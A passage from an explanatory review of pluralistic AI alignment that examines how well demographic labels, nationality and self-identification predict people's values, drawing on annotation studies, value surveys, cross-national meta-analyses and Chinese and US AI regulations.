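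The formula explains the group result better than the population result, because the deviations should more or less cancel across a whole population. In the example, −0.1 for group A and +0.1 for group B average to zero, so a model that ignored labels and predicted 0.5 would be right. Wang, Zhang and colleagues found that profiles also improved the models' estimates of the baseline, which should be the same for every rater. Without profiles, the prompted and trained models predicted near-total agreement too often. For 37% of the texts, they estimated that fewer than 10% of people would be offended, but this was true of only 17% of the texts. With profiles, they made that prediction for about 26% of the texts.

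Some of the population gain may have little to do with what the demographic labels mean. A model that is given only the text, and always picks its most likely answer, gives the same yes or no for every rater, so its average is 0 or 1 however divided the raters were. A model given a different profile each time can vary its answers, and their average will often fall between 0 and 1. That alone would reduce the squared error, even if the variation were random. Repeating the test with shuffled profiles would show how much of the gain comes from this. Balanced accuracy is less affected because it only measures whether the model correctly predicts if the majority found a text offensive. On that metric, profiles raised the prompted models' population score from 67.3% to at most 69.0%.

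### Where categories do help

The case for demographic categories is strongest where people split into opposing camps. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) found that ethnicity and gender consistently caused such splits in ratings of toxicity and hate speech, even when few raters came from a given group. The splits were wider between raters whose stated views on toxicity or religion were further apart. Most of the effect of education, by contrast, came from a few groups.

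Which category matters also depends on what people are judging. Ali and colleagues asked their participants to rate replies to prompts about gender on five qualities. They then tested whether gender, age, politics and ethnicity predicted each rating. Only seven of the 20 combinations showed a clear difference:

| Quality rated | Categories that made a clear difference |
|---|---|
| Toxicity | Gender |
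| Stereotypical bias | Gender |
| Helpfulness | Age |
| Sensitivity | Politics, ethnicity |
| Emotional awareness | Politics, ethnicity |

A developer who carefully balanced a panel by ethnicity in order to measure toxicity would have balanced something that made no detectable difference here.

Ali and colleagues report that men rated the replies 18% less toxic than women did, and that Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did. These percentages come from an ordinal regression, so they most likely refer to odds rather than to points on the rating scale. On that reading, the differences are smaller than they sound. If half of the White participants gave a reply a high rating for emotional awareness, about 59% of Black participants would. If half of the women called a reply toxic, about 45% of the men would. These gaps are smaller than the one in the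 invented example, and most people's ratings would not reveal their group.

Members of the same group also disagreed with one another. Ali and colleagues measured agreement on toxicity with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. It ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black participants.

Even so, the group differences persisted after training, with gaps of 3 to 5 percentage points between the paired models. Black participants rated the replies as more emotionally aware than White participants did, but the models trained on White participants' ratings scored higher for emotional awareness. Similarly, liberals gave lower ratings than conservatives, but the models trained on liberals' ratings scored higher. A plausible explanation is that harsher raters reject more replies, so training on their ratings changes the model more.

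Ali and colleagues had another language model, GPT-4o-mini, score every trained model's replies against a single standard of emotional awareness, after checking that it agreed with human experts 85% of the time. The experiment therefore shows that models trained on different groups' ratings behave differently, but it doesn't show that Black users would prefer the model trained on Black participants' ratings. Asking new participants from each group to compare the two models would test that directly.

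Choosing the raters also mattered less than deciding how to handle their disagreements. Training on every rating reduced toxicity much more than training on the majority's rating, and this difference was over twice the difference between models trained on women's and men's ratings.

### Combining attributes

A combination of demographic labels might predict a person's values better than a single label. *DVMap* (Zhu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) builds profiles from 11 attributes in the World Values Survey, an international poll that asks about values directly. The attributes include country, gender, age, income, occupation, education and religion. *DVMap* discards a profile's answers to a question when people with that profile answered it differently, then trains models to predict the remaining answers.

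The filter improved accuracy on new profiles. A model with 4 billion parameters scored 44.3% before training, 46.5% after training on data that included divided profiles, with the majority's answer as the target, and 47.9% after training only on undivided ones. A version with 8 billion parameters reached 48.6%, about the same as OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o. Because the test profiles were absent from the training data, the model can't have succeeded by memorising individuals, as Orlikowski and colleagues' model did. Some of the gain may come from learning how people usually answer this survey, but combinations of attributes probably carry some information.

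People who share 11 attributes can still disagree with one another. Only about 32.8% of the samples shared a profile with any other sample. The rest passed the filter automatically because there was no one with the same profile to disagree with. The filter removed about 9% of the samples. If that is a share of the whole dataset, it is more than a quarter of the samples in which disagreement was possible. Zhu and colleagues drew their test profiles from the filtered data, and their best model still got more than half of the answers wrong. It tended to be less accurate on questions that divided people more (a correlation of −0.86).

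Young points out that anyone who keeps splitting categories ends up with individuals. When a profile has only one member, a developer can't tell whether it captures something people share or only identifies that person.

### When a label predicts well

Demographic labels predict people's answers best when they relate to the subject of the question. Reviewing earlier work, Orlikowski and colleagues note that a rater's identity seems to matter most when the text concerns that identity, as when LGBTQ people rate homophobic posts. Zhu and colleagues found that, in particular areas of the World Values Survey, religion, income and occupation were among the best predictors of answers and did better than country.

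Political party is the clearest case. In the United States, Democrats and Republicans differ far more over abortion or gun laws than men and women do. If two parties are the same size, and 80% of one and 20% of the other support a law, the gap is 60 points. Party then explains 0.6² = 36% of the variance in support, nine times as much as the label in the earlier example, and a guess based on party alone is right 80% of the time. Part of the reason is that many people choose their party, unlike their age band, because they agree with it, so the label already reflects some of the views it is used to predict.

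Party is a less useful category for questions that aren't about politics. In Ali and colleagues' data, ratings of sensitivity and emotional awareness differed clearly by political orientation, but ratings of toxicity, helpfulness and stereotypical bias did not. A developer can cheaply test whether a category is worth using by asking a few hundred people the relevant question and checking how much the answers differ between groups and within them.

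### What happens when a model gets a label

A survey collects a group's judgements from its members, but demographic conditioning requires the model to produce them from what it learned about the group from its training text. The model's judgements may therefore differ from the group's, even if the demographic label predicts people's ratings well.

Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, tested this with 23 open models of 4 to 70 billion parameters, using the intimacy, offensiveness and politeness ratings from Orlikowski and colleagues' collection. Their procedure has four steps:

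1. The model rates a text on a five-point scale with no profile in the prompt, and the researchers record the probability it assigns to each of the five answers.
2. They compare this distribution with the ratings that a real group, such as Black annotators, gave the same text.
3. They add a profile with one or two attributes to the prompt, such as "woman" or "Black woman", and record the probabilities again.
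4. They check whether the profile moved the model's distribution closer to the group's or further away.

The score for comparing two distributions is based on how much probability would have to move along the scale, and by how many steps, to turn one into the other. It ranges from 0 to 1, where 1 is a perfect match.

One example is a profane comment about male politicians telling women what to do with their bodies. Four men and four women rated how offensive it was. The men all chose the second or third point on the scale. Two of the women found it not offensive at all, one chose the middle, and one found it very offensive. The two groups have the same average, so comparing only averages would show no difference between them.

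With no profile, the 70-billion-parameter Llama model matched the men with a score of 0.76 and the women with 0.64. The profile "man" raised the men's score to 0.91, but the profile "woman" raised the women's score only to 0.67, because the model then put 84% of its probability on "not offensive at all" and almost none on "very offensive". It had moved toward the women's most common answer and no longer reflected the disagreement among them. Eight raters are too few to draw conclusions about men and women in general, but the example shows that the scores depend on how well the model matches the spread of a group's answers, as well as the most common one.

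Across all the texts, models without a profile were closest to White and college-educated annotators, and about equally close to men and women. Among instruction-tuned models, which developers have adjusted to follow requests, the match with White annotators and the match with Black annotators differed by 0.047 on average, equivalent to shifting about 19% of the probability by one step. Leaving the label out of the prompt therefore doesn't make a model neutral. Santurkar and colleagues found much the same with opinion polls.

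Adding the label moved base models, which have learned only to continue text, closer to every group on average. Of the 12 instruction-tuned models, five improved and most of the others got worse, so the average effect was close to zero. But labels moved the instruction-tuned models closer to White annotators and men, and further from Black annotators, Asian annotators and women.

The harm was mainly in ratings of offensiveness. Asking an instruction-tuned model to answer as a Black annotator reduced its match with Black annotators by 0.074 on this task, and asking it to answer as a Black woman reduced the match by 0.087, the largest effect in the experiment. On intimacy the loss for Black annotators was small, and on politeness the match did not fall for any minority group. These results don't show that demographic conditioning hurts minority groups in general, but offensiveness is the task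 for which a developer is most likely to want a minority's perspective.

### Why labels push models the wrong way

Occhipinti and colleagues compared how much a demographic label changed models' ratings with how much that group's own average rating differed from the overall average. On a scale from 0 to 1, Black annotators' offensiveness ratings were 0.052 above the overall average, and the label "Black" raised the instruction-tuned models' ratings by 0.080. Women's ratings were only 0.003 above average, but the label "woman" raised the models' ratings by 0.039. Asian annotators gave lower politeness ratings than average, but the label "Asian" raised the models' ratings.

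Occhipinti and colleagues call this moving toward a stereotype. The figures for women fit that description well, since the models produced a difference that the annotators didn't show. Exaggeration can't be the whole explanation for Black annotators, because a model that started at the overall average and moved 0.080 instead of 0.052 would still end up closer to their average. The result also depends on where the model starts. On offensiveness, adding a label tended to raise instruction-tuned models' ratings, moving them away from the human ratings, whichever group the label named. The more a label raised the ratings, the worse the match became, with a correlation of −0.93.

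The same thing happened in reverse with politeness. The models rated texts as much less polite than people did (0.38 against 0.58 on average), and labels tended to raise their ratings. This brought the models closer to people's ratings, but only five of the 11 profiles moved them in the direction that group differed from the average. The labels had mostly corrected an unrelated error, though a developer who saw only the improvement might think the models had learned the groups' perspectives.

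A different prompt may improve the predictions. Occhipinti and colleagues took the models' ratings from the next word, so the models could not reason first. Wang, Zhang and colleagues compared simple conditioning with a version in which the model first explains whether the rater's group would read the text differently from most people. Their prompt forbids inferring an opinion directly from an identity, as in "as a woman, she would...". Under simple conditioning, the models predicted no difference between the group and the population in the vast majority of cases. When they reasoned first, their predictions followed the groups' real tendencies more closely.

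In one case, a model correctly predicted that a Japanese rater would find a historically sensitive post offensive, although the Japanese raters were generally less likely than others to call a text offensive. Such successes were uncommon. When Wang, Zhang and colleagues looked for differences that depended on the particular text, the prompted models with extra reasoning beat chance by less than 0.04 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Reasoning seems to help models use general information about a group, but so far it does little to improve their predictions of how the group would judge a specific text.

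All of these models are much smaller than today's leading ones. Among the models Occhipinti and colleagues tested, larger ones matched people's ratings better overall, but a label didn't help them any more than it helped smaller ones. It's therefore doubtful that size alone will solve the problem, though results from models of up to 70 billion parameters may not hold for much larger ones.

### More attributes can make it worse

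A fuller demographic description does not necessarily bring a model's answers closer to human ratings. In *Demographic Prompting at Scale*, Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim (2026) tested every combination of the available attributes on five open models and five tasks. They measured agreement with human ratings mainly by Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was usually highest with one to three attributes, or with none, and never highest with the full set.

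For toxicity, the best prompt for the Mistral model included only the rater's LGBTQ status and political affiliation, and raised kappa from 0.276 to 0.323. For politeness, four of the five models did best with no demographic information, and adding race reduced the Llama model's kappa from 0.349 to 0.252.

Part of this pattern comes from the number of combinations available. The toxicity data has eight attributes, which form 28 pairs and 56 triples but only one full set. The best of 56 attempts will usually beat a single attempt, even if they differ only by luck. Luck can't explain everything, since there are more combinations of four attributes than of three, and for most models the full set did significantly worse than no labels on toxicity. But a developer who picks the best of many combinations should check it on new ratings before trusting it.

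Kamruzzaman and colleagues also tested whether the attributes that most affected people's ratings were the ones that most helped the models. They found no significant relationship in any of 25 comparisons, each pairing one model with one task. With only five to nine attributes per task, these comparisons could detect only a strong relationship. Still, a developer can't assume that an attribute that divides human raters will be useful in a prompt. More attributes could help in DVMap and hurt here because Zhu and colleagues trained their models on real answers from people with each profile, while Kamruzzaman and colleagues relied on what the models already associated with the labels.

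### Flattened portrayals

Rating scales leave out much of how a model portrays a group. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, used open-ended questions instead, such as what it is like to be a woman in America today or what the respondent thinks about immigration. They compared the answers of 3,200 people with those of four models that took on 16 identities. Some people answered as themselves, and others as they imagined a member of another group would.

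When the models answered as members of a group, their answers often resembled outsiders' imitations of the group more than members' own answers. This was most consistent for non-binary people and people with impaired vision. GPT-4, answering a question about immigration as someone with impaired vision, wrote about "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border". Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson attribute this pattern to the training text. People seldom mention their own identity when they write, so a passage that names a group may well have been written by someone outside it.

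The other main finding is called flattening. Training rewards a model for producing the most likely words, so its answers vary less than those of the group's members, and differences within the group, such as those between Black women and White women, disappear. A flattened model can correctly give a group's most common answer and still be wrong about most of its members. It clearly fails at distributional pluralism, which aims to reproduce the group's spread of answers.

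On rating tasks, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson found no tendency for models to resemble outsiders. This need not contradict Occhipinti and colleagues, because the two teams asked different questions. A model can be no closer to outsiders than to members of a group, and still be further from the members than it was before it was given the group's label. The models in the older experiment date from 2023 and are obsolete, but the explanation should still apply to any model that learns about groups mainly from text by unidentified writers.

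Some changes reduced these problems without removing them. Prompting the model with a name that suggests an identity, such as Darnell Pierre, instead of the label "Black man" sometimes brought its answers closer to group members' own answers. Making the model's choice of words more random restored some variety.

In *Demographic Pluralism*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a method that allows for different views within each group. For a given survey question and country, a model chooses the relevant attributes and forms groups from them. It then writes several perspectives for each group, predicts how someone with each perspective would answer, and averages the predictions. The method needs no survey answers for training. On GlobalOpinionQA, its estimates for whole countries were 13% to 25% closer to the real survey results than those of an earlier method that gave each broad community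 a single set of answers.

This result favors demographic categories, but Wu and colleagues were estimating the opinions of countries, where errors about individuals can cancel out. They also found that giving every group equal weight worked slightly better than weighting each by its estimated share of the population. Those estimates were rough, because the calculation treated attributes such as education and religion as unrelated. But if accurate proportions hardly matter, much of the benefit may come from having many different perspectives, and the demographic labels may mainly be a way to generate them.

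## Using nationality as the group

Countries are the most common reference group in research on pluralistic alignment, making up 17 of the 38 entries in Wu and Bodhwani's survey. They are convenient because nearly everyone has a nationality and pollsters have asked the same questions in dozens of countries for decades. Unlike an age band, a country also has a government that can make decisions for its members. People can therefore argue for grouping by nationality on the grounds that compatriots share values or that a state has the standing to choose on their behalf, and these two arguments need different evidence.

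### How a country becomes a target

The simplest method takes a country's survey answers as the target, as Durmus and colleagues did with GlobalOpinionQA. Value maps compress many such answers into a few numbers. The Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede produced the best-known set in *Culture's Consequences* (1980), using surveys of IBM employees. Hofstede scored each country on four dimensions:

- Power distance is how far people with little power accept inequality as normal.
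- Individualism is how far people act as individuals rather than as members of a group.
- Masculinity is a preference for competition and success over care and quality of life.
- Uncertainty avoidance is how nervous unclear situations make people.

The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel use two dimensions instead. They found them in World Values Survey data using factor analysis, a statistical method for finding a few dimensions that underlie the answers to many questions. One dimension runs from traditional values, such as religion, deference to authority and national pride, to secular-rational ones. The other runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, such as tolerance and a say in public decisions. The average score of a country's respondents gives the country a point on a map of these two dimensions, and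 a researcher can then measure how far a model's answers lie from that point.

Representing a country as a single point, however, hides how much its people differ. A country where everybody is mildly religious can have the same point as one split evenly between devout people and atheists, though the two would need very different models. The spread is often hard to recover because comparative studies often leave out the standard deviations, as Taras, Steel and Kirkman (2016) point out in *Does Country Equate with Culture?*

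A developer can also skip the survey and put a country's name in the prompt. Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026), in *Whose Norms?*, compared models' choices in social dilemmas with people's, with and without telling the model to adopt a persona with the participant's country, age and gender. With the persona, the average gap between the model's choices and people's fell from about 28 to 22 percentage points for OLMo, but rose from about 9 to 13 for DeepSeek. Averaged across models, American and Indian personas improved the match slightly, while British and South African ones tended to make it worse.

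The language of a conversation sometimes acts as a proxy for nationality, even if nobody intended it to. Zhang and colleagues found that models' replies in English nearly always leaned toward secular-rational and self-expression values, but some models moved toward traditional and survival values in Hindi. For example, when asked to write an introduction to a paper on the importance of Wikipedia, Llama 3.1 8B stressed civic engagement and inclusivity in English, and free access, neutrality and saving time in Hindi. But language is a poor guide to nationality, since Portuguese is an official language of Brazil, Portugal and Angola, and most Indians have a first language other than Hindi. In Zhang and colleagues' survey, half of the Indian participants chose to read the prompts in English.

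### How much variation lies between countries

Taras and colleagues combined 558 studies that had measured values with Hofstede's questionnaire or a similar one, covering 32 countries and regions. Depending on the dimension, 16% to 21% of the variance in values was between countries, and the rest was within them.

If we pick one person from each of two countries, we can guess that the person from the higher-scoring country will score higher. To estimate how often this guess is right, we set the total variance at 1, with 0.2 between countries and 0.8 within them. The averages of two randomly chosen countries then typically differ by √(2 × 0.2) = 0.63 (the root-mean-square gap). The difference between the two people also has an individual part, with a standard deviation of √(2 × 0.8) = 1.26, which is twice the gap between the countries. If values follow a normal distribution within each country,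 the guess is right with probability Φ(0.5), the share of a normal distribution that lies below the point half a standard deviation above its mean, which is about 69%.

So someone who knows only two people's nationalities, and guesses that the one from the more individualist country is more individualist, will be wrong almost one time in three.

Even 69% is probably too high. The data points in Taras and colleagues' analysis are averages of samples, such as the managers or students in one study, and averaging removes most of the differences between individuals. Hofstede reported that country explained only 4.2% of the variance in individual survey answers, and Gerhart and Fang, who reanalysed the same data in 2005, put it between 1% and 7%. The same calculation gives:

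| Estimate | Variance between countries | Chance that the person from the higher-scoring country scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| Gerhart and Fang, lowest | 1% | 54% |
| Hofstede | 4.2% | 58% |
| Gerhart and Fang, highest | 7% | 61% |
| Taras and colleagues, lowest | 16% | 67% |
| Taras and colleagues, rounded | 20% | 69% |
| Taras and colleagues, highest | 21% | 70% |

The low figures have a problem too, because one answer to one question is a noisy measure of a lasting value, and noise makes every grouping look less informative. Some features of the meta-analysis also make countries look less informative. Taras and colleagues merged some places for lack of data, so a difference between Egypt and Saudi Arabia counts as variation within a single "Arab" unit. The studies they combined also come from different decades and used somewhat different methods, which adds variation within countries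 that doesn't reflect disagreement among compatriots. The true figure for a well-measured value is probably between 58% and 69%, which is better than a coin toss but too low for a developer to infer what a particular user cares about.

Taras and colleagues argue that some other groupings explain differences in work values better than country does. Occupation, with seven categories, explained nearly half of the variance in power distance, more than twice as much as country did with 32. They suggest that a lawyer in Manhattan may have work values closer to those of a lawyer in Shanghai than to those of a construction worker a few blocks away. But occupation explained less of the variance in masculinity than country did, at 12.8% against 18.5%. Age and gender explained little of the variance on any dimension.

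They also report that economic freedom, corruption and unemployment outperform country. This is weaker evidence against using nationality than it seems, because all three are national statistics. Everyone in a country has the same corruption score in a given year, so the score can't explain why the lawyer and the construction worker differ. Grouping people by that score mostly means grouping similar countries together, or the same country in different years.

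### Why regions still cluster by nation

Minkov and Hofstede defended the idea of national culture in *Is National Culture a Meaningful Concept?* (2012). They compared the average values of regions within countries and found that regions of the same country overwhelmingly clustered together. If national borders meant little, many more regions should have clustered with regions across the border.

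This can be true even if most variation lies within countries. Suppose that 20% of the variance is between countries, 2% is between regions of the same country, and 78% is between people in the same region. In a large enough sample, the differences between individuals cancel out in each region's average. Only the 20% and the 2% remain, so country accounts for 20/22, or 91%, of the variance between regional averages. Demographic labels likewise did little to predict one person's rating but much more to predict the average of a hundred.

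Minkov and Hofstede's result is a good reason not to split a country into provinces, which would add many groups but little information. It isn't an argument against grouping by occupation or class, because every region has both lawyers and construction workers. If both results are right, values within a country differ mainly by characteristics such as occupation or class, rather than by region. Taras and colleagues accept national averages for questions about nations, such as how values relate to GDP per person.

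### Everyday requests

All of this evidence comes from survey questions that people seldom ask a chatbot, such as how much inequality they should accept. In the survey behind the Community Alignment dataset, Zhang and colleagues instead asked people to choose between replies to ordinary requests, like a wedding toast, a headline for a blog post about Miami, or help talking to one's mother.

The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people, a nationally representative sample of 3,000 from each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 prompts and picked one of four replies to each. For most prompts, two replies leaned toward opposite ends of an Inglehart–Welzel dimension, one was balanced, and one was a Llama model's default reply. Zhang and colleagues scored a secular-rational or self-expression choice as 1, a balanced one as 0.5, and a traditional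 or survival one as 0, then averaged each person's scores.

People's scores varied widely within every country, with many people in each of the four corners of the map. The five national distributions looked similar, and the two dimensions that separate countries so well in the World Values Survey did not explain differences between countries here. The 21 models that Zhang and colleagues tested were far more uniform than the people. Nearly all the models' English replies fell in the secular, self-expressive corner, which contained only 41% of people's scores.

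The finding about countries is more reliable than the one about individuals. Zhang and colleagues excluded the roughly half of choices where people picked the default reply, so someone who saw around seven prompts on a dimension would have a score based on three or four choices. If someone had no leaning and picked at random, their score from four choices would have a standard deviation of about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some of the disagreement within countries is therefore due to chance, and comparing each person's leanings on two halves of their prompts would show how much. Chance can't hide a large difference between countries in the same way, because it averages out across 3,000 people.

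One national difference did appear in the choices that the main analysis excluded. Americans picked the default Llama reply 61% of the time and Indians 35%. The gap may reflect translation quality or taste in style as much as values, but it is still a difference in what people want from a chatbot.

If the main result holds, a developer who tuned a separate model to each country's average would get five very similar models. All five would reflect values near the middle of the map, and people in every country whose values fall in the corners would still not get the replies they prefer.

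### Etiquette in a particular country

*Whose Norms?* seems to support the opposite conclusion. Borah and colleagues built scenarios in which a local custom conflicts with a person's own preference. For instance, a guest at a family dinner in Ukraine can finish the meal and compliment the host, as custom expects, or leave some food on the plate. Changing the country shifted the models' choices by 7.8%, compared with 1% for age and 0.7% for gender.

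These figures describe models, which may have been repeating stereotypes. Llama left the most room for personal preferences in Australia, Brazil, New Zealand, Canada and the United States, and the least in Bangladesh, South Sudan, Pakistan, Sri Lanka and Saudi Arabia. Borah and colleagues caution against treating this pattern as a fact about those countries.

They also asked 200 people from Brazil, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States what they would do in 63 of the scenarios and what would be socially appropriate. Country mattered here as well. The country where the scene took place was the strongest predictor of the answers, followed by the participant's own country. This ranking is less certain than the finding that both mattered, because the scenes took place in more countries than the participants came from, which gave the scene's country more chances to explain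 variation.

Age and gender made no detectable difference, but the regression is weak evidence that they had no effect. Removing them from the model changed its fit by exactly zero, which almost never happens with real data. The most likely explanation is that other terms left in the model carried the same information.

Answers did differ by the participants' own country. Brazilians said they would follow the personal preference 42% of the time, and Americans 23%. This gap was the largest between any two of the five countries, but it would explain only about 4% of the variance in the two groups' choices. Some of the gap may also come from the scenarios, because researchers set each person's scenarios in their own country, a nearby one or a distant one.

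Much of the apparent conflict with the Community Alignment survey probably comes from the kind of question asked, though "country" also means different things in the two studies. A Brazilian and a Briton can agree about how to behave at a Ukrainian table because both are trying to follow Ukrainian custom. Their agreement depends on what they believe about Ukraine and how much they defer to a host, and they may share few other values. In the Community Alignment survey, Zhang and colleagues mostly used prompts with no setting, so the only country involved was the participant's own, and it made little difference. They suspect this is because the requests were everyday and non-political. Inglehart and Welzel, who asked about God, abortion, homosexuality and national pride, found large national differences.

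The obvious test would be to ask the same people all three kinds of question, but nobody has done this yet. Until someone does, the safest conclusion is that a model should pay attention to the country a question is about, and be much slower to infer a user's values from the country they live in. For example, someone in São Paulo who asks about dinner in Kyiv needs to know Ukrainian customs, but their own nationality hardly helps the model if they want help with a wedding toast.

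Borah and colleagues found that participants agreed with one another least when a scene was set in their own country. They often recognised the custom but were more willing to ignore it, presumably because they knew when people can get away with that. The models, by contrast, gave personal preference the least room when both people in a scene came from the same country, and more when one was a foreigner. An Indian user who asks whether to start eating before the host may therefore get a stricter answer than other Indians would give.

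### Nations and cultures

Many anthropologists would object to grouping people by nationality. In *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens*, AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) reviewed 20 tests of models' cultural abilities and criticised several for treating nation-states as cultures. SeaExam, for example, puts Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand under a single label. Another test, LLM-GLOBE, treats Arabic as "Middle Eastern culture", which overlooks Arabic speakers elsewhere.

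They mark six tests as having this fault, which is probably an undercount. They don't mark NormAd, a collection of etiquette stories sorted into 75 countries, from which Borah and colleagues took many of their scenarios.

The critique draws on the anthropologists Akhil Gupta and James Ferguson, who argued in 1992 that nation-states are political constructions, shaped by colonial history and by movements of people and money, and that cultural boundaries don't match national ones. Taras and colleagues give the example of Nigeria, which Britain created in 1914 by merging two neighbouring colonies for administrative convenience. Tribal histories and traditions there often matter more than national institutions. Anthropologists also tend to see culture as something people do and argue about, and a national average leaves out those disagreements.

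A border with an artificial origin can still affect values. People inside it share schools, courts, broadcasters and a labour market, often for generations, and Minkov and Hofstede's findings on regions suggest that this influences what they value. The stronger part of the critique is about what a national label hides. AlKhamissi and colleagues would still keep the nation as one layer alongside local, diasporic and transnational ties, and they accept that it is useful for meeting regulations.

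### Who counts as a member

Nationality is hard for a developer to apply, even though it looks like the most clear-cut of the grouping rules. A hypothetical nurse who was born in Turkey to a Kurdish family, lives in Germany and holds Turkish and German passports would be difficult to assign to one national group.

Researchers disagree about how to classify such a person. Taras and colleagues sorted people by country of residence, which makes the nurse German. They quote one earlier study that went by citizenship, which gives two answers, and another that went by country of origin, which makes the nurse Turkish. A model that goes by language would treat the nurse as German at work and perhaps as Turkish on the phone to a cousin.

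The choice of rule can change the target considerably. Suppose that 30% of people in Germany and 70% of people in Turkey agree with some statement about family duty. The target for the nurse is 0.3 under one rule and 0.7 under another. Averaging them gives 0.5, which describes neither country and may not describe people who have moved between them. Migrants differ from the people who stayed, at least in having left, and they also differ from their new neighbours. A survey of people who moved from Turkey to Germany would be better evidence than either national average.

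The nurse's relatives are part of a Kurdish diaspora, which national averages do not represent as a group. Kurds live mainly in Turkey, Iraq, Iran and Syria and have no state of their own. A hypothetical people might make up 15% of the population in each of four countries. If 80% of them and 30% of everyone else want schools to teach in that people's language, support in each country is 0.15 × 80% + 0.85 × 30% = 37.5%. A model that followed the majority in each country would oppose such schools in all four, although most of the people who would use them want them. Adding more countries to the dataset would not correct this.

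People without any citizenship, such as most Rohingya from Myanmar, don't belong to any group under a rule based on passports. A rule based on residence includes them only if pollsters reach the camps where many of them live.

The United Nations estimated that 304 million people, or 3.7% of the world's population, lived outside their country of birth in 2024. For most other people, residence, citizenship and birthplace all indicate the same nationality. But migrants are the majority in Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, so whose values count as national there depends on whether the group is defined by residence or citizenship.

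### The political case for nationality

The best argument for nationality is that a state has institutions that can hear arguments about how models should behave, settle the dispute, enforce the decision and later reverse it. This argument holds even if compatriots don't agree about anything. Citizens can campaign against the decision and, in a democracy, remove the people who made it. Groups such as women under thirty or people who like blunt replies have no comparable institutions. Of the usual reference groups, countries come closest to giving people this kind of voice.

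On this view, a national survey is the wrong tool because only a decision, such as a law, can authorise anything. A law passed by a narrow majority also applies to the people who disagree with it. Their protection depends on courts and rights rather than on the model expressing their views in a share of its answers.

The argument has limits even in a well-run democracy. Some of the people a rule affects can't vote on it. Our nurse can vote in German federal elections, but a colleague on the same ward with only a Turkish passport can't, though both use the same hospital chatbot. States also have no special standing on many of the things people ask a model about, and few voters would want their parliament to decide, for example, how a model comforts the bereaved.

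### When the state prescribes the values

China is the clearest test of this argument, because its government has told AI companies which values to follow. The Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* in July 2023, and the measures took effect that August. Article 4 required providers and users to uphold the "Core Socialist Values". It banned content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, damages the country's image or encourages separatism. It also banned content that many governments restrict, such as the promotion of terrorism, and required providers to prevent discrimination by ethnicity, belief, sex, age and other attributes.

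The Core Socialist Values are prosperity, democracy, civility, harmony, freedom, equality, justice, the rule of law, patriotism, dedication, integrity and friendliness. Most people anywhere would endorse most of these words. But they would disagree about what "freedom" or "harmony" requires of an answer about Tibet, and under the measures the state decides that.

A technical standard of February 2024, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, made the rule measurable. Providers had to build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of a model's sampled answers had to be acceptable. The model also had to refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. This is a full alignment target, with a test and a pass mark, but it does not depend on P_H, the proportion of Chinese people who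 hold a given view.

Someone who accepts the political case could reply that this is how it should work, since a state has decided and companies can comply. The government consulted on the rules and changed them as a result. The April 2023 draft required generated content to be true and accurate, while the final version called for effective measures to improve accuracy and exempted systems that companies don't offer to the public.

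But the political case depends on the state being accountable to the people it makes decisions for. Chinese citizens who think their government has misread the nation's values can't vote it out, and they have little freedom to organise against the rule. The ban on encouraging separatism most affects Tibetans and Uyghurs who want independence, and they are the least able to change it. On independence, a compliant model can present a narrower range of views than people in China hold. Surveys can't easily measure the difference, because people may hide opinions that could get them into trouble.

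Elected governments prescribe values too. In July 2025 President Trump ordered US federal agencies to buy only language models that met principles of "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality", and the order named diversity, equity and inclusion as a dogma that models should not favour. Many Americans do not consider this neutral. But the order covered only federal purchases, so companies could still offer the public other models, and a court or a later president could undo it. Because of those checks, there is a stronger case that the order represents Americans than that the Chinese measures represent people in China, regardless of the order's content.

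A company may have to follow such rules to do business in a country, but it need not treat them as evidence of what people there value. It should describe the resulting model as aligned to the government's requirements rather than to the nation's values.

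## Letting people say which group they belong to

Under self-identification, a developer who can't decide whether the nurse from a Kurdish family in Turkey counts as Turkish, Kurdish or German could ask the nurse. The answer depends a good deal on how the developer asks, and someone still has to decide which group that answer puts the nurse in, though self-identification seems like the hardest grouping rule to object to.

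### Four ways to ask

Most surveys ask people to pick one option from a closed list. If the list offers only "German" and "Turkish", the dataset won't identify any Kurds, however many took part. Letting people tick several options records more, but it leaves open whether someone who ticks three belongs to three groups or to a single "mixed" one. The General Social Survey, a long-running American poll, handles this by asking people who name several ancestral countries which one they feel closer to, though some can't choose.

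With free text, the nurse could write "Kurdish, from Turkey, living in Bremen". There is some evidence that printed lists miss identities people care about. In *Changing self-identification among immigrants in the United States*, Chen and Li (2025) followed cohorts of immigrants who arrived in the same year. Such a cohort can only shrink, as members die or leave, so if more members report an identity over time, people have probably changed their answers. Between 2000 and 2021, the identities that grew included some that weren't printed on the form and had to be written in. Some of this growth may be an artefact, because in 2020 the Census Bureau added writing space to the race question and began to code more of what people wrote.

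A fourth method is to have people rank their identities by importance. In 2004 the General Social Survey showed 1,213 Americans a list of ten identities and asked which three mattered most in describing who they were. Smith (2006), in *Social Identity and Socio-Demographic Structure*, reports how many chose each:

| Identity | Among the top three |
|---|---|
| Family or marital status | 79% |
| Occupation | 49% |
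| Region of the country | 34% |
| Religion | 31% |
| Gender | 28% |
| Age group | 23% |
| Social class | 19% |
| Race or ethnicity | 16% |
| Nationality | 13% |
| Political party or movement | 4% |

Race, nationality and party, which alignment researchers routinely use, ranked in the bottom three overall, but choices varied widely among respondents. Racial minorities chose race more often than white respondents did, and 82% of people who went to church more than once a week chose religion, compared with 5% of those who never went.

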